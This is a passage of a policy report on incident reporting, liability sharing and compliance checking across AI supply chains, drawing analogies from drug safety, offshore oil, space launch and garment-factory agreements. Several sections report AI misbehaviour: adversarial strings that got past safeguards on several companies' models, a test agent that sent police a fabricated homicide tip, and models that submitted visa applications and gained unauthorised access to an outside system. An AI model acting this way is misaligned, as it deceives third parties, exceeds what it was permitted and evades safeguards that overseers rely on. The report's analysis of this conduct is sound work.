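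### Deadlines in current law

Four sets of rules already fix some of these terms, mainly for reports to governments.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
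| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
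| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The page for the EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but in practice the article binds nobody until the postponed high-risk rules apply. It will then cover the integrator in the example. The hospital must tell the integrator immediately about any serious incident it identifies. The 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that waits ten days could leave the integrator only five. The integrator must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause.

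The Act's definition of a serious incident covers malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly" (DLA Piper, 2025). That seems to include a case where the software omits an allergy from a note and a doctor then prescribes the wrong drug. But if the note software is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and the Medical Devices Regulation governs reports of injuries. Its deadlines are similar: 15 days in general, ten for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two for a serious public health threat. The Regulation also requires a manufacturer that takes corrective action in the field to warn users. The integrator would therefore have to warn its own hospitals, but not those using a rival's software built on the same model.

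The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which doesn't set a reporting deadline in days. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, however, promise a first report within two to fifteen days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. A developer three contracts away from the hospital may learn of its model's involvement late or not at all.

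The enacted text of California's law requires every frontier developer, meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report incidents within 15 days of discovery. Summaries of the law differ on who must report and when the 15 days start. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the duty as one for large developers, while a California State Assembly analysis applies it to any frontier developer but counts the 15 days from the incident.

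California's triggers are much narrower than Europe's. They include injury or death from a loss of control of the model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the Assembly's analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One patient's death after an allergy was left out of their record would probably be a serious incident in the EU, but not a critical safety incident in California.

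New York adopted some of California's definitions but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so a slow investigation could postpone the deadline. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting.

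None of these rules requires a host to report anything unless it is also a developer or provider. The American reports are also of little use as warnings. The public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and companies may remove what they consider trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An integrator that needs to know this week whether its model has started leaving out allergies has to arrange by contract to be told.

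### Comparing a relay with a shared hub

When two hospitals use the same model through different hosts, an incident report takes six steps to get from one to the other under a bilateral chain. The first hospital tells its integrator, which tells its host, which tells the developer. The developer then tells the second hospital's host, which tells that hospital's integrator, which tells the hospital. With a shared hub, the report takes only two steps, because the first hospital reports to one organisation, which warns all the others.

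Suppose each step takes 72 hours, the time GSA's clause gives a contractor to report a violation, and succeeds 90% of the time. The six-step relay then takes 18 days and has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of delivering the warning, while the two-step hub takes 6 days and has an 81% chance (0.9²).

| | Relay | Shared hub |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 2 |
| Time until the second hospital knows | 18 days | 6 days |
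| Chance that the warning arrives | 53% | 81% |
| Chance if three hospitals each report the fault | 71% | 90% |

The relay does better in the last row because the developer will almost certainly hear from at least one of three hospitals. But the developer's warning still has to pass down through three links, and extra reports don't make it more likely to get through. By then, three hospitals have also had the problem.

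These figures assume that every organisation uses all of its 72 hours, though a good integrator might forward an urgent report within the hour. They also assume that failures are independent, whereas a badly drafted clause would fail every time. Finally, they assume that the hub works as fast and as reliably as a single company. If it had a backlog and took 15 days to assess a report, the hub would need 18 days too.

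The calculation also assumes that both hospitals belong to the hub. If each has an 80% chance of being a member, the hub's success rate falls to about 52%, slightly below the relay's. A hub that leaves out a fifth of hospitals therefore needs the relay as a backup.

Companies that can't agree on a hub can still improve the relay. Limiting each link to 24 hours would cut the total to six days. Matching the hub's 81% is harder, because each link would have to work about 96.5% of the time. The hospital could also easily copy its first report to the developer, which would remove two links.

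### False alarms, leaks and liability

Passing incident reports from one company to the next usefully filters out some that can be resolved along the way, whereas a central hub receives them all. For example, an integrator may find that its own software deleted a patient's allergy, fix the fault that afternoon and have no reason to involve the developer.

Suppose 200 hospitals each send a hub five reports a month, and 20 of the 1,000 reports describe a real fault that other hospitals need to know about. The hub's staff recognise 18 of these but also pass on 10% of the other 980, which adds 98 false alarms. Hospitals then receive 116 warnings a month, and fewer than one in six is real, so they may stop reading them. The hub could send urgent warnings only for serious harm and put the rest in a weekly summary, but it would sometimes be slow to warn about a fault that looked minor.

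Leaks are more dangerous when one organisation holds everyone's reports. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker, and a hospital's report may contain a patient's words. That organisation can reduce the risk by telling every member which version is affected and what to switch off, but sending the full details only to the companies working on the repair.

Fear of liability discourages reporting under either form of agreement, but a hub increases that fear because more people learn of the fault. A written report can show that a company knew about a problem, and a patient's lawyer may later ask for it. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Members of an agreement could promise not to use each other's reports as admissions in disputes between themselves, but that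 promise can't stop patients from using the reports as evidence.

In American aviation, pilots send incident reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. An AI hub could also remove names, but only a government could waive the penalties.

### How drug companies divide the work

Drug companies use both forms together. Often one company develops a medicine and another sells it in some countries. The two sign a safety data exchange agreement, a two-party contract for handling reports of side effects. It typically settles which of them keeps the main safety database, which reports to each regulator, and how many days each has to send the other a new case. The partners also regularly compare their lists of cases to find missing ones. An integrator and a host could do the same with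 a monthly list of numbered reports, which would catch many of the failures in relaying reports.

Both companies also report to central databases. In the EU, the company that holds the marketing authorisation must report serious suspected side effects within 15 days to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database. Since November 2017, companies have sent each case there once, and the system forwards it to the national regulator concerned. Doctors and patients can report to regulators directly, so a case can reach the database even if the companies' contract fails.

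Under European guidance, the 15 days start once anyone working for the company, including a contractor, knows of an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, so the company can't gain time by having a contractor collect the reports. An AI agreement could likewise set one deadline for a report to get from the hospital to the developer, instead of restarting the 72 hours at each company. It could also require only four facts in a first report: who is reporting, which software version, what went wrong, and who may be at risk.

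The record of this system is mixed. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected side effects that manufacturers sent to the US regulator between 2004 and 2014. Roughly 10% missed the 15-day deadline, and reports involving a death were more likely to be late. The sample can't include reports that manufacturers never sent.

Some reports stay inside a company because nobody there recognises that they describe an incident, and neither a contract nor a database can pass these on. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that Roche had collected about 80,000 reports through a support programme for American patients without assessing whether they described side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths, though many of these patients were seriously ill and the drugs had not necessarily caused their deaths. The agency later found no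 effect on the balance of the medicines' benefits and risks.

Most of the loss happens even earlier, before anyone files a report. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reported drug side effects with estimates of how many had occurred. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

If hospitals reported only 6% of AI faults and every later step still worked 90% of the time, a warning would arrive about 3.5% of the time through the relay and 5.4% through the hub. Raising the reporting rate from 6% to 30% would help far more than replacing the relay with a hub. AI software has an advantage here because it can record what doctors change. If many doctors start adding allergies to finished notes after an update, the integrator can notice without waiting for a report.

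### Flaws that several models share

A fault may affect models from several developers, and then relaying a report to one of them is not enough, even if it is relayed perfectly. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that got past the safeguards of several companies' models, including closed models they had not used to find the strings. Someone who discovers such a flaw has to report it to each developer separately, and no developer has a contractual duty to tell its rivals' customers.

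*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers would accept reports about safety as well as security, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A coordination centre would send each report to every developer, host or other company that the reported flaw might affect, and help them agree when to publish it.

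FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of a system for reporting incidents across companies. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and asks for more only where relevant. It can send one submission as a machine-readable report to several developers, security centres and incident databases. The person reporting chooses whether to send it and to whom.

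The form's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere, and had some researchers use the form to report real flaws they had found. This is good evidence that the form is usable, but it doesn't show whether developers repair flaws any sooner, which depends on somebody acting on the report. The form doesn't oblige recipients to respond, so an agreement between companies could usefully add a deadline for responding.

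Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but not for a model that omits patients' allergies, because waiting only puts more patients at risk. A common agreement should therefore allow a delay for exploitable flaws and require an immediate warning about flaws that cause harm without an attacker. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about weaknesses, but only with one another.

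### The false tip in Philadelphia

Sometimes the party that needs the warning is outside the supply chain. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "someone matching the description". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

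The tip did little damage. The police said they found it marked as spam and it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They learned of it only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date as 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

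Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of those 81 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only six days. A weekly check of tests that use live websites, combined with this rule, could have cut the total to about ten days.

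Other cases had similar delays. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August, and that the company told the department in October. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company found in August that a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January. A reporting duty that starts at discovery gives a company little reason to look harder for incidents, so the agreement should also set a minimum for how often members check their logs.

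The statutory triggers are of little use in the Philadelphia case, because the tip injured nobody and happened outside the EU. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House announced that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It expected Anthropic to be fully open with the organisations involved and the public. Curi and colleagues note that the White House did not specify in its statement what penalties a company would face for failing to disclose.

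The test created no contract between the police and Anthropic, or anyone else who might have warned them, so no flow-down clause could have covered them. Joining a hub would not have been realistic either, because any organisation with a web form could be in the same position. An agreement has to protect such outsiders without requiring them to sign it. Members could promise to notify any identifiable outsider affected by their system, and to do so within 72 hours of discovering the incident. Under English law, they could give those outsiders a right to enforce the promise, and elsewhere the hub could enforce it on their behalf.

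Outsiders also need somewhere to send reports. California and New York both require an official channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. But an officer who read the tip in July would have seen an anonymous witness's message with nothing connecting it to an AI company. Developers could make their test agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, and a hub could accept reports from people who don't know whose model was responsible.

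Companies can notify an affected party without identifying it publicly. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes the incidents without naming the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each government agency involved. An agreement could likewise require full details for the affected organisation and a public account that names it only with its consent.

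## Settling who pays for harm: offshore oil and space launch

When a warning comes too late, somebody has to compensate the patient. The companies can't use contracts between themselves to reduce what the law lets the patient claim, but they can use them to decide which company bears the cost in the end. The offshore oil and space launch industries have long had to decide who pays for harm on projects where dozens of companies work side by side, often with no contract between them.

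### Fault-based and mutual terms

Under a fault-based indemnity, a company promises to pay for the harm it causes, so if a maintenance firm's welder wrecks an oil company's crane, the maintenance firm pays for the crane. Under a mutual hold-harmless, which the oil industry calls "knock for knock", each company bears its own losses no matter who caused them. The oil company pays for its own crane, and if its staff injure the welder, the maintenance firm pays for the injury.

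The welder keeps his right to sue the oil company. If he wins, his employer reimburses it.

Energy Voice explains why companies accept terms that seem to excuse others' carelessness. A small contractor could destroy a platform worth far more than its whole business. If it had to pay for that, it would either leave the industry or buy expensive insurance and charge the oil company for it. With several contractors doing this, the oil company would pay to insure the same platform several times. The owner knows what the platform is worth and can insure it once for less.

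### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, killing 165 of the 226 people working there and two rescuers. In the House of Lords case *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v London Bridge Engineering Ltd* (2002), Lord Bingham noted that contractors had employed 134 of the dead, while the operator, the oil company running the platform, had employed only 31.

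The operator and one of its contractors were both at fault. The contractor's employee had not fitted a pipe cover securely, and the operator's employee let gas and oil into the pipe. The operator settled with the victims and their families. The operator and its insurers then tried to recover the money from 24 contractors, including firms that had done nothing to cause the explosion.

CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals* describes a contract with both kinds of indemnity that reached the House of Lords. One clause made the contractor pay for losses from its own negligence, up to £1 million per incident. Another made it pay for the death or injury of its own employees even if the operator was partly to blame, unless the operator's negligence was the only cause or the operator had acted with wilful misconduct. The contractor argued that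 it owed nothing under the second clause unless it had been at fault, but the House of Lords disagreed. The contractor also had to cover the extra money that the operator had paid to keep the families from suing in Texas, where damages were likely to be higher.

The ruling ended some 14 years of litigation (Saraceni and Summers, 2016, *Reviewing Knock for Knock Indemnities*). *Knocking at an Open Door*, by Kangisser, Grewal and Duffy, reports that the trial took almost three and a half years and was the longest civil trial in British legal history. Such long litigation counts against terms that are supposed to prevent lawsuits, but much of the argument was about what the terms meant, and later contractors have had less reason to repeat it.

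An indemnity can still fail because of its wording. In a separate case about the same explosion, the English Court of Appeal refused the operator an indemnity because the clause mentioned neither negligence nor breach of statutory duty. AI companies that want a hold-harmless clause to apply even when someone has been careless should say so explicitly in the clause.

### The gap between contractors

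Suppose a scaffolding firm drops a pole on a diving company's equipment. Each has a contract with the oil company but not with the other, so nothing stops the diving company from suing.

Chambers (2014) describes how companies in Norway usually handle claims between contractors through a chain of contracts. The oil company promises to cover each contractor against claims from its other contractors, and makes each contractor promise to bear its own losses. If a diving contractor sues a scaffolding contractor, the scaffolding contractor recovers the money from the oil company, which recovers it from the diving contractor. The diving contractor gains nothing overall, so it has little reason to sue.

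This works only if the oil company agrees to act as the intermediary. Some refuse because a missing clause or an insolvent contractor could leave them paying for the harm.

A contractor outside the indemnities can be left facing the whole claim, even if another company was partly to blame. In July 2002 a fire damaged a supply vessel while a contractor was cleaning its tanks. The vessel's owner sued the contractor, which claimed that the company chartering the vessel was partly to blame and should pay a share. But the owner had agreed to hold the charterer harmless. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the charterer therefore could not have been liable to the owner and owed the contractor no contribution.

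### The North Sea deed

British contractors closed the gap with one multilateral agreement, the Industry Mutual Hold Harmless deed. According to CMS, which helped draft it, the deed took effect on 1 July 2002 with over 90 participants, after long negotiations between oil companies and contractors. Any contractor working in British waters could join at any time. With a few exceptions, members agreed to bear their own losses from offshore oil and gas services, including injury to their people, damage to their property and consequential losses such as lost profits. If two members have a more specific agreement between them, that agreement applies instead.

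According to AGCC, Aberdeen's chamber of commerce, more than 900 companies had signed the second deed, which ran from 2012 to 2021, by the mid-2010s. Each deed lasts about ten years, and members must sign the new one to stay covered. OEUK's *Offshore contractors urged to sign up to new industry liability allocation scheme* (2021) gives the current term as 1 January 2022 to the end of 2031.

The fixed term let the organisers widen the deed in 2022 to carbon capture, hydrogen and renewable energy without amending the old text. But membership can lapse unnoticed. LOGIC, the industry body that runs the scheme, wrote to existing members, but Energy Voice warned that LOGIC's ten-year-old contact list might be out of date. Three days before the deadline, OEUK was still urging companies to register. A company that missed the letter might not have discovered its mistake until after an accident. An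 AI agreement could avoid this by renewing automatically and letting members leave by a set date.

There is little hard evidence of how much the deed saves. LOGIC's managing director told AGCC that it prevents several companies from insuring the same risk and helps smaller firms in particular, but he gave no figures. The scheme is voluntary and has grown tenfold, which suggests that contractors find it useful, although the growth may partly reflect how easy it is to join.

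The deed protects a member only against other members. If three of 24 contractors on a platform have not signed, 66 of the 276 possible pairs have no agreement. Chambers adds that each member relies on the others' ability to pay, whereas in the Norwegian chain it relies mainly on the oil company. It advises contractors to have the oil company cover the risk that another contractor has not signed or cannot pay, but a contractor with little bargaining power may not get this.

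### Cross-waivers in space

NASA gets a similar result from a bilateral chain. Its agreements for the International Space Station contain a cross-waiver, a mutual promise not to sue. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cross-Waiver of Liability* (2008), each party gives up claims against the other parties, the partner states, and all of their contractors, users and customers "at any tier". It must also require its contractors and customers to give the same waiver and require it from theirs. A valve maker and a university with an experiment on board therefore cannot sue each other for damage, even if they have never dealt with each other.

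The waiver has several exceptions. Injured people and their families keep their own claims, and the waiver protects nobody from claims for wilful misconduct. It also does not apply to damage that results from a party's failure to pass the waiver on.

If a space agency forgets to get a waiver from the company that makes its instruments, and that company sues a rocket supplier, the supplier can try to recover its loss from the agency. The agency can't use the supplier's own waiver as a defense, but the supplier still needs a legal ground, such as breach of the agreement, because the regulation creates no new claims. An AI supply chain could use the same rule, so that an integrator that forgot to get a waiver from a hospital would have to pay for any claim the hospital then brought against the developer.

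### The 2016 change to launch waivers

US law also requires waivers for commercial launches, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses. One rocket often carries several customers' satellites, and a satellite may carry equipment that belongs to someone else. The FAA's *Reciprocal Waivers of Claims for Licensed or Permitted Launch and Reentry Activities* (Federal Register, 2016) describes two problems that the old rules caused.

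Customers on the same launch could sign different sets of waivers. The statute required all customers to waive claims against one another, but under the FAA's forms a customer did not waive claims against those who had signed a different set. When a customer joined at the last minute, the launch company had to reopen the original waivers to collect signatures. Since 2016, each customer has waived claims against every other customer on the launch, even those who signed a different set. An AI agreement with several versions would need the same rule.

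The other problem was that the launch company had to collect signatures from its customers' customers, whom it might not know. Now it signs only with its direct customers, who pass the waiver on to their own customers. If a direct customer fails to do so and its own customer sues, the direct customer has to cover the claim. The FAA estimated that adapting the standard form would take about $185 of a company lawyer's time.

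SpaceX wanted its direct customers to also be responsible for claims from companies two steps further down the chain. The FAA refused and made each company responsible only for the next company down. This is fair to a customer that can't control its customers' contractors, but it means a large launch company may have to seek compensation from a small firm it has never heard of.

### Harm to outsiders

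Nearly everyone on an oil platform works for one of the companies involved, and those companies own most of the property, so it is easy to decide which company each loss belongs to. This is harder in the AI chain when a hospital patient is harmed, because the patient works for none of the four companies.

The oil industry often returns to fault-based liability when a third party is harmed. *The Knock for Knock Regime in Offshore Decommissioning Contracts* (Saraceni, 2023) quotes LOGIC's standard contract for dismantling platforms, under which the contractor covers harm to third parties only to the extent that its own negligence or breach of duty caused it. But Maritime Professional reported that many hold-harmless clauses seen by the insurer ITIC left liability to third parties unclear.

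Pollution is sometimes an exception. In the contract for the Deepwater Horizon rig, BP promised to cover claims for pollution originating below the water's surface, even if the rig's owner, Transocean, was grossly negligent. After the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, a US court enforced this promise for compensation to third parties, but not for punitive damages or civil penalties against Transocean, because a company that can pass these on has less reason to behave well. Kangisser and colleagues note that a well-drafted indemnity under English law can cover punitive damages. An AI agreement should therefore state that each company pays its own fines and punitive damages.

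A licensed space launch company must also insure against claims from outsiders. The US government covers successful claims above the insured amount, up to a limit, if Congress provides the money. British nuclear law goes further by making a plant's licensed operator liable for radiation injuries without proof of negligence. The operator must have insurance or other cover, and is the only company the victim can claim from.

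AI companies could copy part of this by contract. They could agree that the integrator will pay a patient promptly, from insurance they all help to fund, and that they will divide the cost among themselves later. But they could not make the integrator the only company liable, because the patient has not agreed to give up claims against the others.

### One claim under three arrangements

Suppose a model update makes the note software leave out allergies. A patient receives penicillin, suffers a severe reaction and wins €900,000. The hospital spends €100,000 rechecking old notes, and the integrator loses €200,000 on repairs and refunds, for a total of €1.2 million. A tribunal would put 60% of the blame on the developer for not testing the update on medical conversations, 30% on the integrator and 10% on the hospital. Liability is uncapped.

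The companies could divide everything by fault. They could instead each bear their own losses, whoever caused them, and divide only the patient's claim by fault, much as LOGIC's contract does. Or they could make the hospital responsible for the patient, as an oil contractor is responsible for its own workers.

| Who bears the loss | All by fault | Own losses held harmless, patient's claim by fault | Patient's claim left with the hospital |
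|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €720,000 | €540,000 | €0 |
| Host | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Integrator | €360,000 | €470,000 | €200,000 |
| Hospital | €120,000 | €190,000 | €1,000,000 |

Now suppose the developer could test every update on medical conversations for €50,000 a year, and that this would cut the yearly chance of this accident from 10% to 2%. The test is worth buying because it saves the companies a combined €96,000 a year (8% of €1.2 million). If they divide everything by fault, the developer's own saving is €57,600, so it runs the test. In the middle column its saving is €43,200, so it doesn't. In the last column it saves nothing. The test pays for itself only if the developer bears at least €625,000 of the loss.

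The hospital's incentives are the opposite. If it could halve the chance of the accident by spending €40,000 a year to give doctors more time to check notes, it would save €6,000 a year in the first column, €9,500 in the second and €50,000 in the third. Leaving the patient's claim with the hospital therefore leads to more checking. But the extra checking costs €8,000 for each percentage point of risk removed, compared with €6,250 for the developer's test.

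The example leaves out the developer's other customers. A test that protects two similar integrators' hospitals would save the developer €86,400 even in the middle column, which is more than enough to justify the test. If hospitals bear every patient's claim, extra customers make no difference, because the developer saves nothing on any of them. Its only remaining concerns would be its reputation, regulators and the risk that a hospital becomes insolvent.

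Caps can have much the same effect as a hold-harmless clause. In the earlier example, Anthropic's standard terms would cap liability at €240,000, so the test would save the developer at most €19,200 a year on this integrator's claims. It would take at least three such customers to justify the test. Unlike the North Sea deed, such a cap mostly protects one side.

Mutual terms may still help safety indirectly. The Shipowners' Club's *The false economy of amending knock for knock clauses* argues that companies can share more documents after an accident if they don't fear the effect on liability claims. The Club is an insurer with an interest in the matter and offers no data, but the argument is plausible, since fear of liability also discourages incident reports. But most of the pressure to work safely offshore has to come from outside these terms. British law has imposed safety duties on offshore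 operators, employers and individual workers since the 1970s, whatever their contracts say about who pays for harm.

### Will anyone insure the loss?

A hold-harmless agreement depends on each company being able to insure the losses it keeps. For AI, this is becoming less certain. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. Insurers worry in particular that one fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once, whereas the explosion of an oil platform is a single event and the platform's value is known.

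In 2025, Lloyd's of London insurers began selling cover through Armilla, a start-up that assesses models, for losses from faulty AI tools. The cover pays when a tool performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. It could therefore apply to a model that starts to omit allergies after an update, but not to one that has always omitted them at the same rate.

Developers' own indemnities are little help to the hospital. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all promise business customers some protection against copyright claims over what their models produce, but these promises don't cover a claim by an injured patient.

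Before signing any mutual terms, each company should therefore send them to its insurer and ask for written confirmation that its policy covers the losses the company would bear. It should also ask the insurer to waive subrogation, the right to take over a customer's claim and sue whoever caused the loss. Offshore contracts commonly require this waiver.

### Terms for the clinical notes

The four companies could reasonably agree to bear their own smaller business losses, such as staff time and refunds, whoever is at fault. Arguing over who caused a €20,000 refund could easily cost more than the refund. Above an agreed amount, fault should determine who pays, because it takes the risk of a large loss to persuade a developer to pay for a test.

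Companies throughout the supply chain should share the cost of the patient's claim according to fault. Any cap on the developer's share should be high enough to make its most useful tests worth running. In the example, that means at least €625,000 if the developer has only one such customer. The company that initially pays the patient needs insurance for the whole claim, because the others may take years to agree on their shares.

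The agreement also needs exceptions. A common one is wilful misconduct, which for AI should expressly include hiding a known fault. Gross negligence is harder to handle, because after a serious accident almost everyone will accuse somebody of it. Haynes Boone's *When Skin in the Game Meets Uninsurable Risk* suggests defining it clearly, limiting it to the conduct of senior staff and capping the resulting liability.

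The companies should check that the terms are enforceable wherever members operate. Saraceni notes that Texas, New Mexico and Louisiana have statutes restricting some indemnities of this kind. Britain's ban on excluding liability for negligent death or injury may be less of a problem, because a hold-harmless clause arguably moves that liability from one company to another rather than excluding it.

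## Checking and enforcing compliance: garment factories and defence suppliers

A developer's promise to test every update on medical conversations does little for the hospital if nobody can tell whether the tests took place. Clothing brands and the US military have both tried to make companies several contracts away keep their safety promises. After a disaster in Bangladesh, many brands moved from separate codes and private audits to one binding agreement. The Pentagon kept its chain of two-party contracts and tried to add a common certificate.

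### Supplier codes and private audits

From the 1990s, clothing brands wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers and paid auditing firms to check compliance. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed 1,134 people. According to *Thirteen years on*, by the global union federation IndustriALL, workers had seen cracks the day before and raised the alarm, but were told the building was safe. *Amidst the trend towards mandatory due diligence* (Wilde-Ramsing, 2021) notes that most of the big brands buying from Rana Plaza, and from two factories that had burned down the year before, had safety policies or codes, all of them voluntary.

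Auditors had visited two of the factories in Rana Plaza, but their audits did not cover the building's structure. Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, had received a well-known workplace certificate about three weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 workers.

Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, studied audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers and found that most of those rated more than once had not improved. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when they had visited the factory before, and when they had less training. Nobody knows the true number of violations, but it probably doesn't depend much on who pays the auditor.

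*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives stronger evidence from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the factories in the study, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. An AI agreement could copy this by having its governing body choose and pay the testers.

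Private audits also tend to miss suppliers further down the chain. Walmart said that one of its suppliers had moved an order without permission to Tazreen, a Bangladeshi factory where a fire killed 112 workers in November 2012. Villena and Gioia (2020), in *A More Sustainable Supply Chain*, studied the supply networks of three multinationals with good reputations. The multinationals expected their direct suppliers to pass standards on, but they seldom did.

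### The Bangladesh Accord

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh took effect in May 2013. Its first signatories were 40 brands and retailers (43 by IndustriALL's count), two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 companies had signed.

Under the Accord, each brand promised the unions that it would make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs. The factories did not sign, so each brand used its own dealings with them to keep that promise. The Accord therefore combined a multilateral agreement between brands and unions with bilateral links between each brand and its suppliers.

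An independent chief inspector oversaw the engineers who inspected the factories. Each factory got a list of repairs with deadlines, and the Accord published the inspection report and the list. A factory that missed its deadlines received warnings, and if it still did nothing, all the member brands had to stop buying from it.

Suppose a factory earns $20,000 a year from each of ten brands, and safe fire exits would cost $100,000. If one brand leaves, the factory may decide that the exits aren't worth the money, but if all ten leave, it loses $200,000 a year. This is what Wilde-Ramsing means by the Accord's "collective leverage".

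Some factories could not have paid for the repairs, however strong the threat. Each brand therefore had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through higher prices, loans or long-term orders.

The unions could enforce the brands' promises. A complaint went first to a committee on which unions held half the seats, and then to binding arbitration if the committee did not settle it. In 2016 the two global union federations brought cases against two brands over slow repairs, and both brands settled. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. Two cases are very few for such a large scheme, perhaps because most brands complied or because arbitration was too expensive for the unions to use often.

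In April 2026 IndustriALL reported more than 48,000 inspections, a remediation rate of 81%, and, in Bangladesh, 1,831 resolved complaints and about 12,600 workers serving on factory safety committees. IndustriALL is a party to the agreement and wants brands to renew it, so it has an interest in reporting good results. The remediation rate presumably refers to the faults that inspectors found, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining faults are or how many deaths the repairs have prevented.

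Publication let outsiders check the brands as well as the factories. In 2015, four campaign groups that were witnesses to the agreement examined H&M's most trusted suppliers and found most of them far behind schedule. According to *The Accord on Safety* by Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the four groups, most of these suppliers still lacked safe fire exits in May 2016. H&M was a member, so a binding agreement did not guarantee prompt repairs.

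The Accord also left many factories uncovered. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, counted more than 7,000 factories in Bangladesh making clothes for export, directly or as subcontractors. The Accord and a rival scheme together covered roughly a quarter of them. Clean Clothes Campaign lists Amazon, IKEA, Nike and Walmart among the companies that had not signed. Non-signatories that buy from the same factories as members can benefit from the repairs without paying for them.

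### Later agreements and the renewal for 2027

Brands and unions signed new agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023. Wilde-Ramsing wrote in April 2021 that brands seemed unwilling to accept another binding text, and they accepted one only after a long campaign. The 2021 agreement had more than 175 members in its first year, and membership reached 300 in September 2026. The scheme has also covered Pakistan since 2023, and inspectors had visited 351 factories there by March 2026.

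In Bangladesh, factory owners challenged the Accord in court, and in June 2020 a new national body took over the inspections. Factory owners share control of it with brands and unions. Clean Clothes Campaign worries about the owners' influence, but the unions can still bring claims against the brands under the international agreement.

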